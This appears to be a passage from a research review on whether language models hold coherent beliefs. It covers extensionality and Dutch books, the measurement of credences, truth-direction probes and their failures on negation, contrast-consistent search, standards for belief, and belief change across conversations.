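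### One event, one probability

Extensionality requires that an event have the same probability however it is described. Filbry and colleagues test this separately from the rules about adding and comparing probabilities. When they asked each question in its own conversation, three models often violated extensionality and the other rules.

Some of Li and colleagues' questions describe the same event in two ways. When the only possible labels are X, Y and Z, "the label is not X" is equivalent to "the label is either Y or Z". Jev's probabilities for the two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, and those of Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, by 0.106. Li and colleagues expected a higher probability for "either Y or Z", because research on people has found that spelling out the possibilities tends to make an event seem more likely. Both models instead gave the higher probability to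 "not X".

Extensionality applies the referential criterion to degrees of belief. It requires the same degree of belief in two sentences that differ only in which name they use for the same thing. Suppose a believer gives 0.95 to "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and 0.4 to "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", and trades tickets at those prices, each paying 1 if its sentence is true. Both names refer to the same man, so either both tickets pay or neither does. A bettor who buys half a Clemens ticket from the believer and sells the believer half a Twain ticket therefore gains (0.95 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.275, whether or not the believer knows about the pen name.

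The bettor can be sure of this profit only by knowing that Twain was Clemens. If the possible outcomes include ones in which they were two men, there is no Dutch book. The mathematics doesn't determine which outcomes to include, so the tester has to choose, just as the tester chooses which background facts to add to a belief store.

A tester can ask the believer how likely it is that Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens instead of assuming it. If the believer gives 0.95 to Twain having written the book and 0.4 to Clemens having written it, these credences imply a probability of at least 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55 that Twain wrote it and Clemens didn't. That is possible only if they were different people, so a coherent believer can give "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" no more than 0.45. A believer who gives it 0.9 contradicts their own other credences, while one who gives it 0.3 may only lack information.

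Dragonevskiy applies the same requirement to the format of a question and argues that ordinary training works against it. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who always affirms a sentence, and half from one who always denies it. Each author writes in their own favourite style 70% of the time and in the other's 30% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the sentence a probability of 0.7 in the first author's favourite style and 0.3 in the second's. These predictions are correct for the text because style is evidence about who is writing, but a user's choice of style is not evidence about whether the sentence is true. A bettor who buys a ticket at 0.3 and sells one at 0.7 is certain to make 0.4. More text of the same kind, or a larger model, would not remove the difference.

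Dragonevskiy also compared Russian yes-or-no questions with English true-or-false ones. The average guaranteed profit was 0.151 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.021 for one with 3 billion, and 0.064 for one with 7 billion. The pattern fits the argument about training but doesn't prove it, since a model can also fail to connect sentences in two languages.

### How to get a credence out of a model

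The simplest way to measure a model's credence in a claim is to ask it for a number. But Hofweber and colleagues point out that believing a claim has a 99% chance of being true is different from believing it with 99% confidence. The number the model states is itself an assertion, and it may not match how strongly the model believes the claim.

They propose a definition based on the probabilities that the model calculates for its next words, called the Minimal Assent Connection. After the question "Is it the case that p?", let a be the total probability of all the ways of saying yes, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". Let d be the total for all the ways of saying no. The model's credence in p is:

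cr(p) = a ÷ (a + d)

If a is 0.6, d is 0.2 and evasive replies make up the remaining 0.2, the credence is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Without the division, a model that often avoided a question would seem to doubt the answer. The definition applies to the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that lied.

The definition doesn't require the credences in p and "not p" to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out this requirement because a believer that violates it still has credences, though irrational ones. A tester who asked only about p, and subtracted that credence from 1 to get the credence in "not p", would miss this kind of incoherence.

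Li and colleagues used a similar method on Qwen3.8-27B, comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. They also had the same model state its probabilities as numbers. The choice of method changed both the size and the direction of the errors:

| | First-word probabilities | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from a total of 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
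| Average total for a sentence and its negation | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Leaned towards no on both, out of 480 pairs | 196 | 10 |
| Leaned towards yes on both, out of 480 pairs | 4 | 47 |

The first-word totals were furthest from 1 for the label "entailment". On average, the statement that this label applied got 0.11 and its negation got 0.42, for a total of 0.53. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence they found comes partly from the method and not only from the model's judgement.

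The method used to measure confidence can also hide incoherence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compared a Qwen model's stated confidence on two-step questions with how often it repeated an answer over 16 attempts. A model that has been given the answer to the first step should be at least as confident about the second step as it is about the whole question. The Qwen model's stated confidence broke this rule on 4.9% of questions, while its repetition rate broke it on 31%.

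Stated confidence did well mainly because the model was nearly certain of everything, and when every number is close to 1, none can be much higher than another. It failed badly on a different test. When the model gave several different answers to one question, at most one of which could be right, its confidence in them added up to about 6 on average instead of at most 1. The repetition measure passes that test automatically, because the shares of 16 attempts always add up to 1, but it reflects the model's degree of belief only if the model varies its answers in proportion to its uncertainty.

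A model can also contradict itself even if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that the claims it gives 70% are true 70% of the time. Matta and colleagues note that a model could be perfectly calibrated on a test by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. If its accuracy were 70%, it would still give 70% to each of two answers that can't both be true.

Extreme confidence affected Dragonevskiy's results too. Within a single question format, the median guaranteed profit against the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was only 0.0001, but the model was almost certain of nearly every answer. A model can easily pass a paraphrase check when it gives both answers probabilities close to 1.

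Dragonevskiy also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to avoid Dutch books. The median profit from bets on a sentence and its negation was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a version without this training. But half of the training runs collapsed. Some models gave every statement a probability of about 0.5, while others gave confident, coherent answers that were largely unrelated to the truth. Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on known facts prevented the collapse in eight of ten runs.

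## Can contradictory beliefs be read from a model's internal states?

The methods described so far use a model's replies or the probabilities of its next words. A probe instead uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to predict whether a sentence is true.

To build a probe, researchers run sentences that they know to be true or false through the model, such as "the city of Paris is in France". At one layer, they record the activations at the end of the sentence, because information in these models flows only forwards and the last position can draw on everything before it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆. After subtracting the average for each number, a simple probe calculates a score:

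score = σ(w₁h₁ + ... + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights, w₁ to w₄₀₉₆, until true sentences score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. The probe receives only a sentence's activations, not its text. The weights define a "truth direction", and the further the activations lie in that direction, the higher the sentence's score.

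If a probe's score measured belief, a model would contradict itself when the probe marked both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, or both as false. It would believe two sentences with the same content to different degrees if their scores differed. However, each score comes from a separate run of the model, so the tester is comparing internal states from two runs, not observing a single state that contains both beliefs. A probe with only two labels can also mark a lack of belief as a denial.

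### The negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried this on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model. They rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell that had done well on subjects such as animals, cities and companies. Their version classified scientific facts with over 80% accuracy, even though its training covered only other subjects. They then negated some of the facts, for example changing "the earth orbits the sun" to "the earth doesn't orbit the sun":

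| Test sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, after further training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy reached only 60%, even after further training that included the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies.

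If a probe is right about only one of a sentence and its negation, it has given both the same label. At layer 56 in the table, this must have happened for at least 82.1 − 37.3 = 44.8% of the pairs, assuming the facts chosen for negation were no harder than the rest. A tester who trusted the probe would conclude that LLaMA had inconsistent beliefs about nearly half of these facts.

Levinstein and Herrmann instead attribute the result to the probe, which they think learned some property that correlates with truth in the training sentences, such as being true and containing no negation. A probe for that property would mark every negated sentence false and score about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 18%, because it would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original. The actual scores lie between these, so the probe may have learned a mixture of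 properties.

### Is the fault in the model or the probe?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the problem is in the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences and tested them on the negated versions. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Perfect sorting gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0.

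The probes worked better on more capable models. They failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four for Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. For the more capable models, the four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the model matters more than the design of the probe. However, any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low standard.

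The choice of layer complicates this conclusion. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using affirmative sentences about cities. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on negated sentences, so they marked true ones as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers didn't have this problem.

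Their explanation uses two directions that Bürger and colleagues described in 2024 in *Truth is universal*. One separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. The other does so for affirmative sentences but is reversed for negated ones. In a simplified version, a probe trained on affirmative sentences picks up both. If g is the contribution of the general direction and q that of the reversing one, the totals are:

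| | True sentence | False sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | g + q | −g − q |
| Negated | g − q | q − g |

The probe always sorts affirmative sentences correctly. It sorts negated ones correctly if g is larger than q and backwards if q is larger. It can't sort them if g and q are equal. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated.

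Testers would therefore find that the model contradicts itself about almost every city if they probed layer 7, but that it is consistent if they probed a middle layer. It makes more sense to treat the early layers as unfinished processing than as beliefs. The difference between layers also weakens the argument that the model is at fault, because Bao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B only at layer 12, where the two directions were about equally strong. A later layer might have passed for more topics. The same explanation doesn't easily cover LLaMA 30B, because the three layers that failed the negation test were all near the end of the model.

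The model may also not be evaluating whether the sentence is true. Poulis and colleagues found that telling a model to assess whether a statement was correct changed its truth directions and could make probes work better across factual tasks.

### "And", "or" and other wording

Truth directions also carry over to some compound sentences. Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". The probes did better than chance on both, but on three topics they did worse with "or". Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable only in late layers for sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe may fail on such sentences only because the model has trouble working out the answer.

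A probe might pass all these tests by relying on wording. To check this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's published probes with a program that used only the words of each sentence. Both were trained on affirmative and negated sentences about cities, then tested on negated sentences about Spanish translations. The program got 50% right, while the probes for two models got 96% and 99%, so the words alone can't explain the probes' success.

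Other directions do seem to depend on wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) looked for an "honesty direction" in five models. The direction's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 after the researchers replaced words, rearranged sentences, or translated questions into another language and back. A tester using this direction could easily find questions with the same meaning but different scores, but those differences would be weak evidence of what the models believe.

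A sentence can also be false without being contradictory, and a truth probe may not show the difference. An exploratory study in August 2026 tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on truths, ordinary falsehoods and impossible statements about 15 topics. In its answers, the model labelled 12 of the 15 ordinary falsehoods "contradictions", but a probe trained on its activations to detect impossibility perfectly separated ordinary falsehoods from impossible statements on new topics (AUROC 1.00). The probe's direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction and closer to the direction for nonsensical sentences.

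The truth probe distinguished impossible statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but scored only 0.20 on impossible versus false statements. If both figures use the same scale, the probe usually gave ordinary falsehoods lower truth scores than impossible statements. A very low truth score is therefore not a sign of contradiction, at least in this one model. Recognising an impossible sentence also doesn't mean that a model has contradictory beliefs, since a consistent believer should also recognise that "it rained and it didn't rain" is impossible.

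### Searching for consistency

All these probes learn from sentences that people have labelled. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction without labels, so that it could reveal what a model knows even when people don't know the answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values:

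1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word.
4. Find the weights that give the lowest average loss, where p is the probe's score:

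loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving everything 0.5, so the confidence term, on the right, penalises scores that are not close to 0 for one of the two texts. Some examples:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
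| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Scores of 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation are coherent, but the loss is lower for 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the scores therefore can't be the model's credences.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with questions followed by wrong answers, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS stayed above 80%. The model's activations seemed to contain information that its answers did not reflect.

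However, CCS cannot test whether a model's beliefs are consistent, because it searches for a consistent direction. Suppose a model did have a direction for belief, and many sentences and their negations both lay at its "true" end. That direction would have a high loss, so the search would favor a more consistent one, whatever it represented.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a direction can minimize the loss without representing truth. It can instead represent any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not, and let p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two scores add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is also zero, and the loss is as low as possible.

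A probe can use only what the activations contain, so the proof doesn't show that CCS will find such a property, but in experiments it often does. When Farquhar and colleagues added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews, CCS could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones, and many of its probes detected the added word perfectly. When they instead added a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. Her opinions about the reviews are as consistent as the truth, so checking for consistency can't establish whose opinions a probe has found.

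Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar result with LLaMA 30B. In the last layer, their CCS probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. The two averages add up to almost exactly 1, but the probe was only 55% accurate. It had mostly learned to detect the word "not", despite the subtraction meant to prevent this.

### Four standards for a belief

The same two philosophers later asked what an internal state would need to be like to count as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

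- **Accuracy:** on settled questions that the model should know about, the beliefs the probe finds are mostly true.
- **Coherence:** the beliefs roughly obey logic and the laws of probability, including for compound sentences, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, as a believer would, to decide what to write.

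No single standard is enough to show that a probe has found beliefs. The probe in the negation test was accurate on affirmative sentences, and the CCS probe gave coherent scores to pairs of sentences, but neither seems to have found them.

Part of coherence is that a belief should depend on the state of affairs a sentence describes, not on its wording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same arrangement, so they should get the same score. Applied strictly, this requirement is the referential criterion, and it would demand equal scores for the Twain and Clemens sentences even in a model that had never learned of the pen name. It is more reasonable for rewordings like the one about the cup, which anyone who knows the language can recognise as equivalent.

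Requiring coherence also makes the search for contradictory beliefs circular. If a state has to be coherent to count as a belief, no tester can discover incoherent beliefs, because each contradiction would be a reason to say that the state was not a belief. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis accepted something like this for people, holding that nobody could have beliefs without some coherence among them.

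Treating coherence as a matter of degree reduces the circularity. A few contradictions among thousands of otherwise consistent scores could be real conflicts between beliefs. Contradictions in 45% of pairs suggest that the probe is measuring something other than belief, though there is no obvious threshold between the two cases.

A tester can also use different evidence for the two steps, by choosing a probe for its accuracy, uniformity and use on one set of sentences, fixing its weights, and then checking its coherence on another set. This doesn't remove the problem completely, because labels given by people are consistent too. If the training set labels "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false, training pushes the probe towards opposite scores for such pairs, so its coherence is weaker evidence about the model. If the training set leaves out negations, a failure on them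 may come from the probe rather than the model.

Some doubts would remain even if a state met all four standards. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes can't distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. During a trial, a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent without believing it. What people accept depends on their purposes and what is at stake, so someone can accept a claim in one setting and its opposite in another without holding contradictory beliefs. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers need to watch how a model behaves as the stakes and evidence change to tell belief from acceptance.

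### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The man can forecast prices well by reversing his uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe the reversed forecasts and trades on his own predictions.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and measuring the effect. Marks and Tegmark had a model judge whether statements were true. They altered its activations so that the probe would classify a true statement as false, or the reverse, and measured how the probabilities of the answers "true" and "false" changed. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a broader test. If researchers shift a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella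 when giving advice for a rainy day. This would be better evidence of belief, because the model isn't just reporting whether a sentence is true.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that the probability margin between two answers can change without changing which one the model gives. A large enough change to the activations might also damage the model's answers for reasons unrelated to belief, so researchers also need to try changes of the same size in other directions.

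Interventions can also help explain why a model's answers conflict. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models, which had learned only to continue text, with versions that had also gone through post-training, which turns a model into an assistant. Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, with or without negation. But when a statement contained a negation, the answers of several base models didn't reflect this information. Post-training corrected those answers.

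Laubrock then traced the source of the improvement by copying activations between the two versions of a model, a method called activation patching. From the middle layers on, the improvement came from activations at the positions after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, activations for the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested this way. Post-training had therefore mainly changed how the models turned their representations into answers.

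A tester who probed a base model's activations would call the model consistent, even though its answers to questions could contradict each other. The base models' activations met the standard of accuracy but not the standard of use, so it would be too generous to say that these models had consistent beliefs and merely failed to express them.

The same approach could test an apparent contradiction. Suppose a probe classifies both "Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and "Twain did not write *Huckleberry Finn*" as true. A researcher could push the activations for each sentence towards falsehood in turn and ask the model related questions, such as who created Huck or which novels Twain wrote. If each change altered the answers as losing that belief should, that would be good evidence that the model held both beliefs. If changing the activations for the negated sentence made no difference, the contradiction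 would more likely be a probe error.

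## Do conflicting answers show that one believer holds conflicting beliefs?

If one shop assistant says the shop closes at five and another says six, at least one is wrong, but neither has contradicted themselves. Two conflicting answers from a language model may be similar. Testers often ask a model related questions in separate conversations, so that one answer can't influence another. The answers then come from separate runs of the program, and they amount to a self-contradiction only if a single believer holds both.

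### Which part of the system is the believer?

The obvious candidate for the believer is the model itself, meaning the numbers that training fixes and every conversation uses. Another candidate is an instance, which is the model running in one conversation. Two instances share everything the model learned in training, but neither can normally read the other's conversation.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the believer is something close to the instance. He holds that people talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", states that explain behaviour as beliefs do, whether or not they are real beliefs. These quasi-agents belong to the memory thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. The hardware is a poor candidate because companies run one model on many machines, and successive replies in a conversation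 can come from different ones. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the question of where the believer is reasonably interesting but thinks it leads to a dead end.

A model can also play characters, or personas, and one conversation can include several. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider three views the strongest. One identifies the mind with the instance, because attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, connects the stages of a conversation in a way that resembles psychological continuity. The other two identify it with a persona, either within one instance or across all the conversations in which the model adopts it. The choice between these views changes what counts as a contradiction:

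| The believer is | Conflict between two conversations, same persona | Conflict between two personas in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| The instance | Disagreement | Contradiction |
| A persona within one instance | Disagreement | Disagreement |
| A persona across instances | Contradiction | Disagreement |

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests whether a model believes a false claim it has made by asking follow-up questions whose answers should depend on that belief. For a model playing someone who thinks the Earth is flat, one such question is what happens to a ship that keeps sailing west. A judge labels each reply as consistent with the belief, inconsistent with it, hedged or incoherent. An inconsistent reply is a good sign that the model was only reciting the claim, but a consistent one is harder to interpret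 because a model that is playing the role well could also give one.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answers depend on the instance. They took 30 cases in each of their three domains and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case several times. They then continued each piece of reasoning several times and asked for a probability. The piece of reasoning that an answer followed typically explained about half of the variation in a model's answers to a case, whereas it would have made no difference if only the model mattered. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict those that followed another, so the instances also had a lot in common.

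Comparing answers shows how much instances of a model agree, but it can't establish whether they are one believer or several. Even one person may reach different conclusions when thinking about the same question on two different days.

### Several stores in one mind

Even if the model is the believer, its conflicting answers need not come from one contradictory store. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), gives an example from his own life. He used to believe all of these:

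- Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
- The railway nearby runs roughly north–south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

Lewis uses "roughly" to mean within 20 degrees. If the first two sentences are true, the angle between the street and the railway is at least 50 degrees, so the three sentences cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

Lewis says he never believed the conjunction of the three sentences. His beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, each consistent. One contained the sentence about the street's direction, another the sentence about the railway's, and both contained "they are roughly parallel". Different fragments operated in different situations, never all at once. When the fragments came together, his beliefs changed immediately, and he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

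On this account, a person believes whatever at least one fragment implies. Someone can therefore believe p and believe q without believing "p and q", because p and q may be in different fragments. The account also avoids explosion, because deriving that the Moon is made of cheese takes both a sentence and its negation, and no fragment contains both.

Rescher and Manor's logic also draws inferences from consistent parts of a store, but the sentences alone determine those parts. Lewis's list would yield three pairs, one of which, the street's direction with the railway's, was in neither of Lewis's fragments. Fragments depend on how a believer stores or uses information, so a tester can't find them from a list of the believer's sentences alone.

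Lewis also allows a stricter way of counting beliefs, in which a person believes only what every fragment implies. Counted this way, Lewis believed that the street and the railway were parallel but had no belief about which way either ran.

A tester could tell a fragmented believer from one with a contradictory store by checking how its answers vary with the situation. If the beliefs are in fragments, the same situation should bring back the same answer, and related answers in each situation should fit together. While the fragment about the street was active, for example, Lewis should have said that the railway ran more or less east–west too. A model that affirms a claim in English and denies it in Arabic fits this pattern if it does so every time and also accepts, in each language, the consequences of the answer it gives there. If its answers flip at random, it has no stable fragments.

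The tester can also present the conflicting sentences together. If the believer held the conflicting beliefs in separate fragments, it should notice the conflict and give up at least one of them, as Lewis did. A believer that keeps affirming both sentences has a conflict within a single fragment. But the test can be done only once in a conversation, because it brings together the fragments it is meant to detect.

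### One conversation or two

Filbry and colleagues compared the two ways of asking. They wrote 30 sets of questions about future events, ten for each of three rules, and put them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, Gemini gave these answers:

| Rule | One question | Another question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation total 100% | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election: 50% | A candidate who is not a Democrat wins: 55% |
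| A stronger claim is no more likely than a weaker one | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | Russia controls at least 75%: 80% |
| Two descriptions of one event get the same probability | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches "four figures": 10% |

When the questions in a set were asked in separate conversations, the answers broke the rule being tested in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were all asked in one conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set out of 30 for Gemma. Qwen's rate also fell markedly.

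The high figures come partly from a strict standard. Filbry and colleagues sampled one answer to each question, with some randomness, and counted any deviation. A model that gave 30% for one wording and 31% for the other would fail. Some pairs were also not exactly equivalent. Qwen gave a 70% chance that courts would "block" certain restrictions on postal ballots and a 60% chance that they would "strike down" the restrictions. These answers are consistent, because a court can suspend a rule without striking it down. Another pair asked whether Elon Musk would "be removed" as head of Tesla and whether he would "still be" its head, which leaves out the possibility that he resigns.

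None of this explains the 20-point gap in the Donbass answers. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation shared across conversations. They recommend that AI systems for scientific research keep an explicit record of their beliefs from one conversation to the next.

Consistent answers within a single conversation are weaker evidence of belief than they look. Once a model has written that a Democrat has a 50% chance of winning, it can subtract that number from 100 to get its second answer. It could do the same if the first number had been 20 or 80, so the second answer shows that the model can subtract, not that it had a settled view of the election beforehand.

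If each instance is a separate believer, these results come from many fairly coherent believers who disagree with one another. If the model is the believer, its credences are either incoherent or fragmented, and repeating each question would help to decide which. If Gemini gave 3% to one description of the conflict and 10% to the other every time, the wording would be activating different stable fragments. Answers scattered between 3% and 10% for both descriptions would make it more likely that Gemini had no precise credence.

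### A secret that nobody wrote down

A model may also lack a settled belief within a single conversation. Luo, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) with a version of twenty questions. One model received ten numbers, or ten things such as animals, and had to choose one secretly. A second model tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation so far and asked the first model in the copy which item it had chosen. They then continued the original conversation, which did not include that question.

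The model's secret choice changed at least once in nearly every game. The table gives the share of turns on which it changed, and the share of games in which a judge found contradictions in the model's spoken answers. All four models were running without a separate reasoning mode:

| Model | Numbers: choice changed | Numbers: answers contradictory | Things: choice changed | Things: answers contradictory |
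|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed 1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |

Claude named a different number after every turn, but the judge found no contradictions in what it told the other player. Random sampling can't explain the changes, because the researchers had turned it off for these models.

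Luo and colleagues describe this as a drift in the model's internal goal, but the model may never have made a choice. A human player can cheat at twenty questions by choosing nothing and giving answers that always leave at least one possible item. The model's choices stayed the same only when the conversation stated what it had picked, which suggests that it otherwise worked out a new answer each time it was asked.

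The case also depends on who the believer is. "I chose 42" and "I chose 17" can't both be true of one game, but the model gave these answers in separate copies of the conversation, so no single instance said both.

Training could improve one kind of consistency without the other. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to their starting values, its choice changed on 14% of turns instead of 37%, but its spoken answers were still contradictory in every game. In a different kind of training, they rewarded the right word when they asked the model for its choice. This cut contradictory games to 14%, but the choice still changed on 32% of turns.

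In a game like this, a model may contradict itself by making a mistake, such as misjudging whether its number is prime. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) rules this out with multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so a model can't fail because it didn't know the answer. The questions test whether the model's belief stays the same as the text continues.

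Size alone did not make models more consistent on this test, but further training on computer code and mathematics did. The models with that training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and answers that look consistent don't necessarily occur together, which fits the results from the guessing game.

### Changing one's mind

Someone who believes a claim on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday after hearing a good argument has not contradicted themselves. A model that affirms a claim early in a conversation and denies it later may also have changed its answer in response to a good argument. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* that some new information should change a model's beliefs and some should not.

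Models often change their answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. When the other model tried to persuade it with information, GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position less often, in 24.9% and 27.2% of cases respectively.

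Reading had a smaller effect, even though the texts were by or about political figures and were up to 80,000 words long. It changed Grok 4's answers to 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5's to 13.5%. When the models did their own research on these topics, no model changed more than 11% of its answers.

These figures don't show how many of the changes were faults. Moral dilemmas rarely have an agreed answer, and a debater who never changed position would be a poor reasoner. The figures also include any changes a model would have made if someone had simply asked the question twice.

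For some questions, mathematics determines how far a belief should move. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by how much more likely the evidence is under the first. Filbry and colleagues invented four proteins, told Gemma 4 31B that each was equally likely to be the one in a sample, and gave it a laboratory measurement. The measurement practically ruled out two of the proteins and was 29 times as likely for one of the remaining two as for the other, so the probabilities of those two should be 29/30 and 1/30, or about 0.967 and 0.033. When the model had to answer at once, it gave 0.643 and 0.357, which is a move in the right direction but not nearly far enough. When it could reason first, it gave exactly the right numbers.

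Hofweber and colleagues doubt that rules like this apply to current language models. They argue that evidence comes from observing the world or learning from others, and that it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. But a model can learn a measurement from a prompt much as a person can learn one from a letter, and Gemma used the measurement correctly. Their doubt is more persuasive about retraining, because a model whose internal numbers are altered by engineers to correct a false belief has not responded to a reason. Its beliefs should still be consistent afterwards.

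### Does inconsistency count against having beliefs?

An inconsistent language model could be irrational or arational. Hofweber and colleagues call a toaster arational because the standards of rationality don't apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because those standards do apply and the person fails to meet them.

On one view, beliefs are supposed to be true, so a false belief is defective. Imagining has no such aim, so someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if they aren't one. A model that only predicts text doesn't aim at the truth either, and a simple, false picture of the world would serve it better than an accurate one if it predicted the text better. Such a model has no beliefs, on this view, so its conflicting answers are not conflicting beliefs.

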